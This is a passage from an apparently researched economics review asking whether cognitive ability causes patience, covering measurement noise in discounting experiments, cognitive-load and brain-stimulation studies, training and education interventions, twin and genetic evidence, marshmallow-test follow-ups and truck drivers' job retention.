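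In a second experiment, 645 people stated after each list how certain they were that their answer matched their true valuation, and they completed two of the lists twice. They expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions and gave a different answer in 60% of the repeats. Between a delay of one month and a delay of seven years, the implied annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 when people had doubts and by a factor of 2 when they had none. The decline was only a tenth as large in decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency as in the rest, and Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90% of it. That figure would be too high if people who feel certain also have different preferences, as they may. But doubt also predicted a steeper decline when the researchers compared decisions made by the same person, which fixed differences between people cannot explain. The results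 were similar for 500 people who chose between food-delivery vouchers, with real vouchers at stake.

The third experiment made the task harder. Some of its 302 participants saw amounts written as sums, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, and the others saw dates written that way. Everyone had 25 seconds per list. Average doubt rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, the share of inconsistent repeats rose from 60.4% to 67.2%, and discount rates fell more steeply with delay. This is the best evidence that difficulty causes the pattern, because the researchers controlled how hard the problems were.

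### From errors to ability

Enke and colleagues' main analyses include no test of cognitive ability, but several other studies have found that less able people make more of these errors. Burks and colleagues found that truck drivers in the top quarter on the IQ test were about 15% more likely to make consistent choices. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues cite a study of 672 students in Zurich, about 6% of whom switched back and forth on a list of choices about risk, which is inconsistent with stable preferences. Students who solved more pattern problems switched back and forth less often (a correlation of −0.21).

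Doubt is also associated with apparent impatience, at least over medium delays. In lists with a wait of four to six months, the annual discount rate was about four points higher for each additional ten points of doubt. If less able people are more often in doubt, they will look less patient on lists like these.

Errors also affect the evidence on present bias. Enke and colleagues compared two ways of measuring it. The first fits the beta-delta formula to choices over delays of many lengths, and in the mirrors, errors distort it badly. The second keeps the wait between two payments the same and moves both into the future. With real delays, moving the payments lowered the annual discount rate by about three or four percentage points, and the drop was unrelated to people's doubts. The equivalent change in the mirrors did not lower the rate at all. The second measure therefore seems to capture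 a real but small present bias.

Burks and colleagues used something close to the first method, since no two of their pairs of dates had the same wait. If error-prone drivers overreacted to short waits, the model would have estimated a low β for them, so the link between IQ and β could come partly from errors. The Santiago study used the safer design, with a one-week wait in both lists, and found a link between maths scores and present-biased choices that was small enough to be due to chance. These results weaken the case that abler people are less present-biased, but do much less to weaken the case that they are more patient.

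### When noise produces impatience

This report has so far treated noise as something that distorts the measurement of patience. Some economists think noise is also one cause of impatience.

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Myopia and Discounting*. Imagine a woman who does not discount the future at all but sees it dimly. Her impression of a future reward is its true value plus a random error, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, as σ² × t. She also knows from experience that rewards vary, with an average value of zero and a variance of v. A statistician who wants the best estimate from a noisy impression shrinks it towards the average, and the noisier the impression, the more it should shrink. Her best estimate is

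impression × v / (v + σ² × t) = impression / (1 + k × t), with k = σ²/v

This is the hyperbolic formula that psychologists use to describe impatience. If k is 0.25 per week, she treats a reward worth 100 in four weeks as if it were worth 50 now, even though she does not mind waiting. If a more able person's impressions have half the variance, his k is 0.125 and he treats the same reward as worth 67. In this theory, ability makes people act more patiently without changing how much they care about the future.

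Burks and colleagues proposed a related explanation for their drivers' choices. They suggested that people judge the value of an option with some error, that the error is larger for complicated options such as a later payment or a lottery, and that cognitive skill reduces it. This would explain why drivers with greater cognitive skill were both more patient and more willing to take risks.

Whether noise makes people undervalue the future depends on what they expect before they look closely. If the woman in the example expected a typical reward to be worth 80 rather than 0, she would lower an impression of 100 only to 90 and raise an impression of 60 to 70. Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, point out that Gabaix and Laibson's theory produces falling discount rates only under fairly strong assumptions about these expectations. The mirrors are also hard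 to explain with this theory, because people made similar errors when no reward was delayed.

Enke and Graeber prefer a more general version, in which an uncertain person drifts towards some default answer:

average answer = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for people who think more precisely. The table applies the formula to a reward of 100, a monthly δ of 0.96 and a default of 50, with λ at 0.9 for a precise thinker and 0.6 for a noisy one.

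| Delay | True value today | Precise thinker's answer | Noisy thinker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96 | 91 | 78 |
| 17 months | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 84 months | 3 | 8 | 22 |

The noisy thinker looks very impatient over a month but much more patient than the precise thinker over seven years. Enke and Graeber found this crossover when they compared people with more and less doubt about their answers. Doubtful participants were also twice as likely to change a choice after seeing professional economists' advice, which suggests that many of them saw their answers as possible mistakes rather than matters of taste.

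If noise explained the whole link between ability and patience, less able people should look less patient over short delays and more patient over long ones. Frederick's survey of CRT scores partly fits this pattern, since the gap between high and low scorers was much wider for a one-month wait than for ten-year waits. But the low scorers never became clearly more patient than the high scorers, and the longer offers also had a lower return from waiting, so the longer delay may not be why the gap shrank.

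The two accounts of noise lead to different conclusions about the link between cognitive ability and patience. If errors only pull answers towards the middle of a list, the link is an artefact and would vanish or reverse on another list. If noise makes people undervalue the future whenever they think about it, less able people do act less patiently, in their own finances as well as in the laboratory, even though they care about the future as much as others do.

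### Estimating preferences and errors separately

With enough choices from each person, a researcher can try to estimate patience and mistakes at the same time. Jagelka (2020) did this in *Are Economists’ Preferences Psychologists’ Personality Traits?*, using data from 1,224 Canadian students aged 16 to 18, each of whom made 55 choices between lotteries and 48 between earlier and later payments.

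His model describes a student by an average discount rate, an average aversion to risk, the amount by which each of these wobbles from one question to the next, and a "trembling hand" rate, K. This last number is the probability that a student picks the option she likes less. The chance that she chooses the later payment is

p × (1 − K) + (1 − p) × K

where p is the chance that she prefers it at that moment. If p is 0.9 and K is 0.04, she chooses the later payment 86.8% of the time. The data can separate wobbling preferences from mistakes because the two leave different traces. A student whose preferences wobble switches at slightly different points on different lists. One who makes mistakes switches to the later payment and then back again on the same list, even as the later payment grows.

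The average student made a mistake in about 4% of choices, though a quarter of students did so in more than 10%. Students with greater cognitive ability made fewer mistakes. Ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in K, and personality explained little of it. Conscientiousness, the personality trait of being organised and self-disciplined, was the strongest predictor of discount rates and accounted for a third of their variation. Jagelka concludes that personality shapes people's preferences, while ability affects whether they choose what they prefer.

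If that is right, much of the simple link between ability and patience in such data reflects mistakes. In the raw data, students with higher ability made fewer impatient choices and fewer reversals. But his measure of conscientiousness weakens the conclusion. The survey had no full personality questionnaire, so he used students' reports of their ambition, diligence and ability to delay gratification. Because the last of these is a form of patience, the measure will predict patience. The measure of ability included school grades, which depend on diligence as well as reasoning. It is therefore hard to know how much of the effect he attributes to conscientiousness would be attributed to ability in a study with cleaner tests of both.

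### When real money is at stake

Errors should become rarer when people have a reason to concentrate. In *Patience, Cognitive Abilities, and Cognitive Effort*, Bortolotti, Dohmen and colleagues (2021) argue that imagining the future takes mental effort, which people with lower cognitive ability find more burdensome. Less able people therefore take the money now to avoid that effort when little is at stake, but think it through and choose more like everyone else when the stakes are high. The link between ability and patience should then weaken as the stakes rise.

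Researchers compared paid and hypothetical choices among 107 adults in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia. In the paid task, people chose between 100 lari on the following Monday and a sum eight weeks later that rose from 100 to 195 lari over 20 rows. One participant in five received the payment they had chosen in a randomly selected row. The stakes were high, since the city's median household income, adjusted for household size, was 330 lari a month. In the hypothetical task, an interviewer offered 100 lari today or more in 12 months and adjusted the later sum over five questions. The researchers measured ability with the CRT, a numeracy test, participants' ratings of their own maths, and the interviewers' impressions of the participants.

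As predicted, the link between ability and patience was weaker in the paid choices. It was also weaker, or absent, when both payments were in the future.

But the two tasks differed in more than money. The paid task used a printed list and an eight-week wait, while the hypothetical one used spoken questions and a one-year wait. The paid list also began on Monday rather than today, so it offered less immediate temptation. Scoring may also have affected the result, because 13 people switched more than once on the paid list and Bortolotti and colleagues counted only their first switch, which makes a confused person look patient. If the less able participants were the ones who switched back and forth, this rule would weaken the link in the paid task only. With 107 people, the result is a reason to test the idea again with matched tasks, but it does not prove that effort explains the link.

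### What errors leave unexplained

Errors probably create part of the measured link between ability and patience, but several findings suggest that they cannot create all of it.

The German study by Dohmen and colleagues is the hardest to attribute to errors. Its median participant switched at about row 12 of a 20-row list, slightly past the middle. Random errors would make people like this look more patient, so if less able participants made more errors, they should have looked a little more patient than they were. Yet they looked less patient than more able participants, which errors could explain only if most of the error-prone people would otherwise have switched early.

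The effect of ability on errors also seems too small to explain the German link. In Jagelka's Canadian data, a student whose ability was one standard deviation higher made mistakes about one percentage point less often. On a 20-row list, that can shift the average number of early choices by at most a fifth of a row. The difference in Germany was about one and a half rows. Ability may matter more for errors in Germany, because German adults vary more than Canadian students in their last year of school, and Andersson and colleagues found that older people's choices were noisier. But even if it mattered three times as much, errors would explain less than half of the German link.

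Poor arithmetic does not fully explain the link between cognitive ability and patience either. In Germany, the link shrank only a little when Dohmen and colleagues took account of whether people had thought about market interest rates, and the animal-naming test, which involves no numbers, predicted patience on its own.

Students in Santiago did not need to calculate an interest rate to see that 550 pesos is more than 500, and those who would wait a week for more money had an obvious answer in every row. Yet only 28% of the students in 2004 always took the larger sum. For errors alone to produce this figure, every student would have had to tick the wrong box in about 19% of rows, nearly five times the Canadian average. Poor arithmetic is also unlikely to explain the impatient choices of Harvard undergraduates with perfect maths scores.

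The Santiago list is nevertheless the kind on which errors most exaggerate the link between ability and patience, because a student who truly prefers to wait can only err towards impatience. Some of the link found in Santiago must therefore come from mistakes. If an extra standard deviation of maths ability lowers the error rate from 19% to 18%, that alone raises the share of students who always take the larger sum by about two percentage points. The actual increase was seven points in 2004 and eleven in 2005.

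Long delays provide another check on whether errors explain the link between ability and patience. Someone who answers the five questions of Yeh and colleagues at random will, on average, appear to value the delayed sum at half its amount. At the monthly δ of 0.96 that Enke and colleagues estimated, the true value falls below half after about 17 months. Most of the ten-year span in the American study lies beyond that point, so if the participants discounted at a similar rate, random answers would have made error-prone people look more patient. Yet when the delayed sum was $200, abler participants were more patient. This argument is weaker for the $40,000 payments, because people discount large sums less and the true value would stay above half for longer.

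A direct test would be to repeat the Danish experiment with delayed payments. Each person would complete one list on which most people switch early and another on which most switch late. If errors explain the link between ability and measured patience, more able people should look more patient on the first list and less patient on the second. If more able people really are more patient, or if noise makes less able people undervalue the future on both lists, more able people should look more patient on both.

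## Tests of whether ability causes patience

Errors probably do not explain the whole link between cognitive ability and patience. Ability might make people more patient, for example by helping them resist temptation or see the point of waiting. Patience might instead build ability, since patient children may study more, and studying raises test scores. Or a third factor, such as genes or a comfortable home, might produce both. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a single survey, because all three would produce the same correlation. They have therefore tried to change how people think and see whether their patience changes, or to find out which trait comes first in childhood.

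### How ability could produce patience

One proposed explanation is deliberate control over impulses, as in the two-systems theories. In a model that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published in 2006, each person has a long-run self, who cares about the future, and a succession of short-run selves, who care only about the present. The long-run self can overrule the short-run one, but doing so takes effort.

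Suppose Iris can have 100 today or 130 in four weeks. Considered calmly, she would rather have the 130. The short-run self values the options at 100 and 0, so waiting means resisting a temptation of size 100. If each unit of temptation costs c to resist, waiting is worth

130 − 100 × c

to her, and she waits if this is more than 100, which requires a c below 0.3. Someone with plenty of mental capacity has a low c. If Iris's c is 0.2, waiting is worth 110 and she waits. If she has to memorise a phone number while she chooses, her c might rise to 0.4. Waiting is then worth 90, and she takes the 100.

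If the choice is instead between 100 in four weeks and 130 in eight weeks, neither option gives her anything today, so she has no temptation to resist and waits for the 130 whatever her c is. The model also implies that people with little spare mental capacity should look most impatient when the immediate reward is a tempting one, such as food.

Another explanation is *broad bracketing*, which means judging a choice as part of a larger whole instead of on its own. A student in Santiago who considers only the choice in front of her compares a snack today with a slightly bigger snack next week, and may reasonably want the snack today. A student who brackets broadly notices that she can buy today's snack with other money, take the 550 pesos next week, and end up 50 pesos better off without waiting for the snack. More able people may be more likely to notice this, and acting on it takes no willpower.

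Benjamin and colleagues note that if people are patient because they see that money from the experiment is interchangeable with their other money, ability should be associated with patience about money but not about other things. This explanation would fit Frederick's finding that high scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test were no more willing to wait for a longer massage. It would also fit the finding that truck drivers' patience rose with IQ just as much when both payments were in the future, which is hard to explain with the impulse-control model.

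### Choosing while remembering digits

If spare mental capacity makes people patient, using some of it up should make them less patient. Psychologists test this by giving people something to remember while they choose. This *cognitive load* occupies working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and work with it.

The best-known of these studies, *Impulsive Decision Making and Working Memory* (Hinson, Jameson and Whitney, 2003), offered people a choice between $100 to $1,000 now and $1,200 to $2,000 after a delay of one week to two years. In one condition, participants saw five random digits before each choice and had to recall one of them afterwards. In the control condition, they only pressed a key to match a digit on the screen. The average discount rate, k in the hyperbolic formula, was 0.65 in the memory condition and 0.30 in the control condition. In a further experiment with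 real money, participants also discounted more steeply under working memory load.

Franco-Watkins, Pashler and Rickard (2006), in *Does working memory load lead to greater impulsivity?*, reanalysed the data from the first experiment. They estimated a k for each participant in each condition and counted any choice that contradicted it as an error. People whose k rose more under load also tended to have a larger rise in errors, with a correlation of 0.88, or 0.53 without three extreme cases. If load had only made people want the money sooner, their choices should have fitted the higher k as well as they had fitted the lower one.

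The participants usually preferred to wait, so random answers would have made them look more impatient. They took the immediate money in 25% of choices in the control condition and in 30% under the digit load. If people had made a fifth of their choices under load by coin toss, that alone would have raised the share to 30%, with no change in their preferences. The three extreme participants took the immediate money 51% of the time under load, about as often as if they had tossed a coin for every choice. When Franco-Watkins and colleagues replaced choices from the control condition with random ones, k rose steadily with the share they replaced.

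Hinson and Whitney replied that the correlation between errors and k disappeared without four outliers and was also absent in their later experiment. Franco-Watkins and colleagues answered that only three participants were outliers by the usual standard, and that these had moved just as far as random answering would have moved them. They also suggested that people in the later experiment may have chosen each option about equally often, in which case random answers would not have shifted k. This last argument is weaker than the others, because if random answers could not shift k in that experiment, they cannot explain the small increase that did occur.

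In *Taxing executive processes does not necessarily increase impulsive decision making* (2010), Franco-Watkins and others then ran their own experiment with a more demanding task, in which 53 people had to generate items while they chose. They found that the load made choices more inconsistent but not more impulsive.

Two other experiments did find steeper discounting. *The Effects of a Working Memory Load on Delay Discounting* reports it for 623 young adults, both with and without a history of drug problems or antisocial behaviour. In *Working Memory Depletion Affects Intertemporal Choice Among Internet Addicts and Healthy Controls*, both groups discounted more steeply when the memory task was harder. But in these experiments too, random answers could have made the average steeper if most participants would otherwise have waited.

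Economists' results have been no more consistent. Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making*, made people remember either one digit or eight. In their first experiment, which used hypothetical choices about time, the eight-digit load made people slightly more patient. They attributed this to the lack of real payment, and in their second experiment the load made people less patient about money. It did not make them less patient about consumption goods or more likely to choose unhealthy snacks. The impulse-control model implies the opposite, since snacks should be more tempting than money. The results fit broad bracketing better, because a distracted person has less attention for thinking about what else the money could do.

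The first experiment did not replicate. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, repeated it with 198 people at Virginia Tech, using the original software. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting the original effect on choices about time. Remembering eight digits instead of one clearly strained people, and their success at multiplication fell from 74% to 59%. Yet they chose an earlier payment due today 37% of the time with one digit and 34% with eight, and one due later 29% of the time in both cases. The choices were hypothetical, as in the first experiment, so the result does not bear directly on the second experiment, in which load made people less patient.

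Benjamin and colleagues had also tested the effect of a cognitive load, on 37 students from the year below the school-leavers in Santiago. The students had to remember seven digits during half of the sections of the questionnaire, and were paid for a section only if they remembered correctly. The estimated effect of the load on patience was −0.04 for payments available now and 0.16 for distant ones, each with a standard error of about 0.35. One standard deviation of maths ability had an estimated effect of 0.28 among the school-leavers, and the group of 37 was too small to detect an effect of that size in either direction. The load may also have been too light, since remembering the digits did not consistently lower the students' scores on a maths quiz.

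Stress also interferes with deliberate thinking, and it does not seem to make people impatient either. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) reached that conclusion in a systematic review and meta-analysis, *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*.

Cognitive load thus reliably makes people choose less consistently, but its effect on their patience is doubtful. This counts against the idea that, to wait, people need free working memory at the moment of choice. It is much weaker evidence against other ways ability could affect patience. For example, ability could help people learn about saving over their lifetimes, and having to remember eight digits would not make them forget what they had learned.

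### Giving reasons and picturing the future

Another way to test whether thinking affects patience is to prompt people to think more. Benjamin and colleagues had the same 37 students make their choices about time again, writing down a reason after each one. One student who preferred 500 pesos now to 650 in a week wrote that it was "very little silver to wait one week". Among the 20 students who had first answered without a cognitive load, the average number of patient choices rose from 4.25 to 5.05 out of 6, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

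The rise in patience may still have had little to do with giving reasons. Every student answered the ordinary questions first and the questions that asked for reasons near the end of the session, and no comparison group answered the ordinary questions twice. Practice alone might have made students more patient, or they might have guessed that the experimenters thought waiting was the better answer. Benjamin and colleagues also found hints that writing reasons had a smaller effect on abler students, as one would expect if those students already thought of the reasons unprompted, but 20 students are too few to tell.

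Experiments that help people picture the future have given more consistent results. *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention* describes brain-imaging experiments that paired offers of a later payment with reminders of something the participant would probably be doing then, such as "35€ in 45 days (vacation Paris)". People chose to wait more often when they saw these reminders, and three further studies found the same. In four other studies, people who interacted in virtual reality with a computer-generated image of their older selves discounted less steeply afterwards.

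These results support Böhm-Bawerk's suggestion that people undervalue the future because they fail to imagine what they will want then. Ability could make people more patient if abler people picture the future more readily, but the experiments did not test this, because the reminders changed what participants had in mind when they chose, not their ability.

Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reviewed 98 studies of attempts to make people more patient about money and judged prompts to think about the future the most promising method. Most experiments with these prompts lasted one session and measured discounting immediately afterwards, so they show that patience responds to circumstances but not that the change lasts. Repeated practice also worked in at least one study, *Imagining the Future*, in which participants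 trained to imagine future events discounted less by the last session than a control group, although the two groups had discounted similarly at the first.

### The prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is active when people plan, hold information in mind or restrain themselves, so it may help explain the link between ability and patience. *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting* reports brain scans of 103 healthy adults doing a working-memory task. Activity in the left anterior prefrontal cortex correlated at 0.26 with g and at −0.40 with the steepness of discounting. The paper concludes that this activity partly mediated the link between g and discounting, meaning that the link was weaker after accounting for the activity.

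How much the link weakens depends on its original size. If g and discounting correlated at −0.23, as in the pooled studies, the area's activity would account for about two-fifths of the correlation. The link between g and brain activity (0.26) multiplied by the link between brain activity and discounting at a given level of g (about −0.37) is −0.10.

A correlation with brain activity is no better evidence of causation than a correlation with questionnaire answers. People who try harder at the memory task may show more activity in this area, and they may also try harder on an intelligence test and think more carefully about money. Motivation would then produce all three correlations.

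In an experiment published in 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses through the scalp to briefly disrupt activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area toward the side of the head. People who received the pulses on the left side chose a smaller immediate reward over a larger later one more often, but people who received them on the right side did not. The left-sided pulses did not affect choices when both rewards were in the future, and they did not change how attractive people rated each reward.

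This is the best evidence for the impulse-control model. People's opinion of the rewards stayed the same, but they were less able to act on it when they could have a reward immediately. However, the experiment disrupted healthy brains for a few minutes, and differences in ability between healthy people need not work the same way. Impulse control of this kind also cannot explain why higher-ability drivers were more patient about future payments, so it can account for only part of the link between ability and patience.

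### Training working memory

The most direct test would be to make people more able and see whether they become more patient. In 2011, Warren Bickel and colleagues appeared to do something close to this. They gave memory training to some of 27 adults in treatment for stimulant use and sham training to the rest, and only those who received the real training discounted future rewards less afterwards. But Scholten and colleagues report that a later study of 56 patients taking methadone for opioid dependence did not replicate the result.

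Kable, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *No Effect of Commercial Cognitive Training on Brain Activity, Choice Behavior*, ran a larger trial with healthy adults aged 18 to 35. They asked half the participants to use Lumosity, a commercial programme of games that exercise memory, attention and problem solving and get harder as the player improves. The others played ordinary video games that do not adapt to the player. Both groups had 50 half-hour sessions over ten weeks, and 128 people completed the trial.

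The Lumosity group improved at the games they practised, but their discounting did not change, whether Kable and colleagues measured it with the hyperbolic formula or estimated β and δ. Their brain activity during the choices did not change either. Both groups improved by the same amount on standard tests of cognitive ability, and by no more than people who had only taken the tests twice.

The trial therefore cannot show whether ability affects patience, because it did not raise anyone's ability beyond what practice would have done. Even if the training had raised ability, the trial would probably have been too small to detect an effect on patience. With 64 people in each group, the smallest difference in patience it could reliably detect is about half a standard deviation, or perhaps a third after adjusting for scores from before the training. If the entire correlation of 0.23 in the pooled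 studies arises because ability causes patience, training would have to raise ability by at least 1.5 standard deviations, or more than 20 IQ points, to produce even the smaller of these differences, and no known training comes close to that.

Adding electrical brain stimulation to the training has not helped so far. A review, *The use of combined cognitive training and non-invasive brain stimulation*, found only one study that measured discounting, and in that study discounting did not differ between people who received real current and those who received fake current.

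### Schools and lessons in patience

Schooling raises intelligence scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of compulsory schooling laws and similar natural experiments and estimated that an extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. If schooling also makes people more patient, the increase in ability may be the reason.

Patient children stay at school longer, so comparing people with more and less schooling cannot show whether schooling makes people patient. Francisco Perez-Arce avoided this problem by studying a public university in Mexico City that had admitted some of its applicants by lottery. A few years later, the applicants who had won places were more patient than those who had lost. This is good evidence that education can cause patience, at least among young adults who want to study. It does not show that greater ability was the reason,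 because other effects of university could also have made them more patient. Students learn to work towards distant deadlines, meet people who plan careers, and can look forward to a higher income.

Any effect on patience that runs through ability is likely to be small. If patience rises by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability, a gain of five IQ points, or a third of a standard deviation, would raise patience by 0.08 standard deviations. A simple experiment would need more than 5,000 people to detect this reliably.

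Other programmes have tried to teach patience itself. In Turkey, Sule Alan and Seda Ertac randomly chose primary schools whose teachers would give a course that encouraged children to imagine their future selves and weigh later benefits against immediate ones. Children who had taken the course later made more patient choices between real rewards, and the difference was still there almost three years afterwards. *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?* (Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch, 2022) compared this experiment with eight others that used random assignment and real payments. Most of the other courses taught people how to manage money.

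| Country and participants | Length of the course | Effect on patience |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, primary school children | 1 hour | None detected, but the estimate is imprecise |
| Turkey, primary school children | About 16 hours | Large, and still present almost three years later |
| Germany, secondary school students | 4.5 hours | None after 4 to 12 weeks |
| Spain, 15-year-olds | 10 hours | Not statistically significant overall after three months |
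| Germany, 16-year-olds | 8 hours | None |
| Tanzania, young people | 11 weekly television episodes | None after three weeks |
| Uganda, members of youth clubs | 15 hours | None after one year or five |
| Tanzania, adults | 21 sessions | Fairly large for women, none for men, after two months |
| Philippines, adults | 16 hours | None after two years |

On average, the courses made people 0.081 standard deviations more patient, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Kaiser and colleagues found that the results varied much more than chance would explain. Participants' age explained most of this variation, with larger effects for younger people, and course length explained a smaller share. However, they estimated the influence of age from only nine studies, and the largest effect came from the longest course in primary schools.

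The 4.5-hour course in Germany did not make students more patient, but they made more time-consistent choices and were less inclined to judge each choice in isolation. This is one of the few experiments on time-consistent choice rather than patience. It suggests that people can be taught to consider choices together, known as broad bracketing, and that those who learn it may choose more consistently without placing more weight on the future.

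Kaiser and colleagues then tested the role of age within a single experiment in western Uganda. They randomly chose half of 108 villages for a financial education programme of four to five hours. Small groups worked through cases about budgeting, saving, borrowing, business investment and mobile payments, and the programme stressed the benefits of putting off consumption. Fifteen months later, interviewers telephoned the participants, who were aged 16 to 82, and asked them to divide 6,000 shillings (about $5 in local purchasing power) between an earlier and a later date. Each person made this choice four times, with interest of 11% or 20% on the money left for the later date, and one of the four decisions determined a real payment.

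The programme made no difference across all 1,217 people in the analysis, but it had a large effect on those aged 24 or younger. In this group, people who had not taken part assigned 77% of the money to the earlier date, and participants assigned about 15 percentage points less. The young participants had higher estimated discount factors but the same present bias, so they had become more patient in general but no better at resisting immediate money in particular.

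This result needs confirmation, because it comes from one subgroup in an experiment with no overall effect, and because participants of similar age in the earlier experiment in Ugandan youth clubs had about three times as many hours of teaching but were no more patient one or five years later. The new experiment also left out about a fifth of the people who had done the task, because their choices were inconsistent or showed future bias. The proportion was similar with and without the programme, so this should not have created the effect, but the result applies only to people who understood the task.

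Even if lessons like these make children and young adults more patient, they are weak evidence that ability causes patience, because a teacher who explains the benefits of saving changes what people believe and value, not how well they reason. The lessons do show that patience is not wholly fixed early in life, so experience could also produce the differences in patience between more and less able adults.

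### Twins and genes

Twin studies measure how far genes account for differences between people. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in the same home. In the simplest version of the method, the share of variation due to genes is

2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between one twin's score and the other's. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.3, genes account for 40% of the variation. Andrey Anokhin and colleagues used twins to study choices between sooner and later rewards in adolescence. In work they published in 2011, genes accounted for about 30% of the differences at age 12 and 51% at age 14.

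Intelligence is also partly genetic, so some of the same genes might influence both traits. Genome-wide studies look for such genes by comparing DNA at millions of points across many people. Sandra Sanchez-Roige and colleagues published the first large study of discounting in 2018, with 23,217 customers of 23andMe, and estimated that common variants explain about 12% of the variation. This is much less than the twin estimates, partly because those also include the effects of rare variants. The later study by Thorpe and colleagues, which found the genetic correlation of −0.39 between steep discounting and intelligence, estimated about 10%.

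If ability causes patience, every gene that raises ability should also raise patience slightly, and a genetic correlation will follow. But the same correlation will appear if patience causes ability, or if some genes affect both traits separately. A rough calculation can still say something about the direction. Common variants explain about a fifth of the variation in intelligence scores. If the genetic correlation arises only because ability causes patience, a standard deviation of ability must raise patience by

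0.39 × √(0.10 / 0.20) = 0.28 standard deviations.

If it arises only because patience causes ability, a standard deviation of patience must raise ability by

0.39 × √(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.55 standard deviations.

Unless some other influence raises one trait while lowering the other, the ordinary correlation between them should then be at least as large as these numbers. The correlation Shamosh and Gray found is close to 0.28 but less than half of 0.55. Measurement error explains part of the gap with 0.55. If people's scores on a discounting task correlate at only 0.6 when they repeat it, the 0.55 shrinks to 0.33. This is mild evidence that the two traits are not linked only because patience builds ability, and it does not rule out genes that affect each trait separately.

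A genetic correlation between ability and patience partly reflects the home that parents provide. It can also arise because people tend to choose partners with similar education. A patient person may therefore have children with an intelligent one, and the children will inherit variants for both traits even if no single variant affects both. Comparing siblings largely avoids both problems, because each sibling receives a random mix of their parents' variants.

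### Children who wait

The case that patience builds cognitive ability, rather than the reverse, rests mainly on studies of small children. In experiments that the psychologist Walter Mischel began at a Stanford preschool in the late 1960s, an adult left a child alone with a treat, often a marshmallow. The child could stop waiting at any time and get a smaller reward, or wait until the adult returned and get a larger one. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported in 1990 that children who had waited longer did better on the SAT as teenagers. In the version of the task that best predicted later scores, the correlations were 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for maths. Benjamin and colleagues note that some researchers take this as a sign that self-control is the more basic trait and builds cognitive skill.

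Those two correlations come from only 35 children, most of them from families with ties to a leading university. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan (2018) repeated the analysis with more than 900 children, focusing on those whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute a child waited at age 4 was associated with school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15. This association was half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by a further two-thirds when they compared children with similar family backgrounds, home environments and early cognitive ability.

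That reduction suggests that waiting is largely a sign of advantages that children already have at 4, including ability. The adjustment could also remove too much, because a patient toddler may learn more before the age of 4, and part of her early ability would then be a result of her patience. But the timing of the waits also fits poorly with the idea that self-control steadily builds skill, because most of the difference in later achievement was between children who gave up within 20 seconds and all the others. Some of these children may not have understood the offer or trusted the adult, and neither has much to do with patience. However, Watts and colleagues ended the wait after seven minutes, so they could not distinguish children who would have waited eight minutes from those who would have waited fifteen. This probably made the link between waiting and later achievement look weaker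 than it is.

Jessica Sperber and colleagues followed up 702 of these children at age 26 and reported in 2024 that waiting time had a correlation of 0.17 with educational attainment. After similar adjustments, almost none of the links between waiting time and adult outcomes were statistically significant. If patience at 4 builds ability later, the effect is probably small. However, the marshmallow test is a poor measure of patience because it tests a small child only once, and a better measure might show a larger effect.

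Benjamin and colleagues tested whether children who did well in maths became more patient 17- and 18-year-olds, using marks that a school in Santiago had kept from the students' first six years. Among students tested in 2004, one standard deviation in early maths marks had an estimated effect on patience of 0.24, about as large as the effect of current maths scores. Among those tested in 2005, the estimate was 0.004. The average of the two is about 0.14 with a standard error of 0.09, which is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the link between maths scores and patience at the end of school. Marks also depend on doing homework instead of playing, which itself takes patience, so even a clear result would not have shown that ability came before patience.

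## Saving, work and health over the long run

Saving for old age takes decades, while laboratory experiments record choices made in seconds. If people with higher cognitive ability are better at following long-term plans because they are more patient, ability should predict how people work, save and look after their health, and patience should explain much of the link. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with personnel records, large surveys and decisions about much larger sums than experimenters can offer.

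### Staying in a job for a year

Most of the trainee truck drivers had borrowed the money for their training from the company. The company cancelled the debt after 12 months of work, but anyone who left earlier had to repay all of it at once. Burks and colleagues followed the trainees through the company's personnel records and found that more than half left before the 12 months were up. About three-quarters of those who left quit, and the rest were dismissed.

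Drivers in the top quarter on the IQ test were about twice as likely as those in the bottom quarter to stay for six months. The gap remained large after Burks and colleagues adjusted for background and personality, as they had done for patience. They also estimated the risk that a driver still at the company would leave at any given moment. This risk was about a third as high for a driver with the highest possible IQ score as for one with the lowest (a ratio of 0.34, where 1 would mean no link). When they added scores on the planning game Hit 15, the IQ ratio rose to 0.56 and the ratio for the game was 0.59, so planning skill probably explained part of the link between IQ and staying.

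Patience explains almost none of the link between IQ and staying. Staying for six months correlated at 0.183 with IQ, but only at 0.055 with β and 0.011 with δ. Multiplying the last two figures by IQ's correlations with β and δ, and adding the results, gives the correlation with staying that IQ would have if it kept drivers in the job only by making them more patient:

0.139 × 0.055 + 0.126 × 0.011 = 0.009

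which is a twentieth of the actual figure. Even if half of the variation in measured β and δ were error, correcting for it would only double the result. Drivers who made consistent choices in the experiment, without switching back and forth, were also more likely to stay, and this correlation (0.103) was stronger than the one for either measure of patience.

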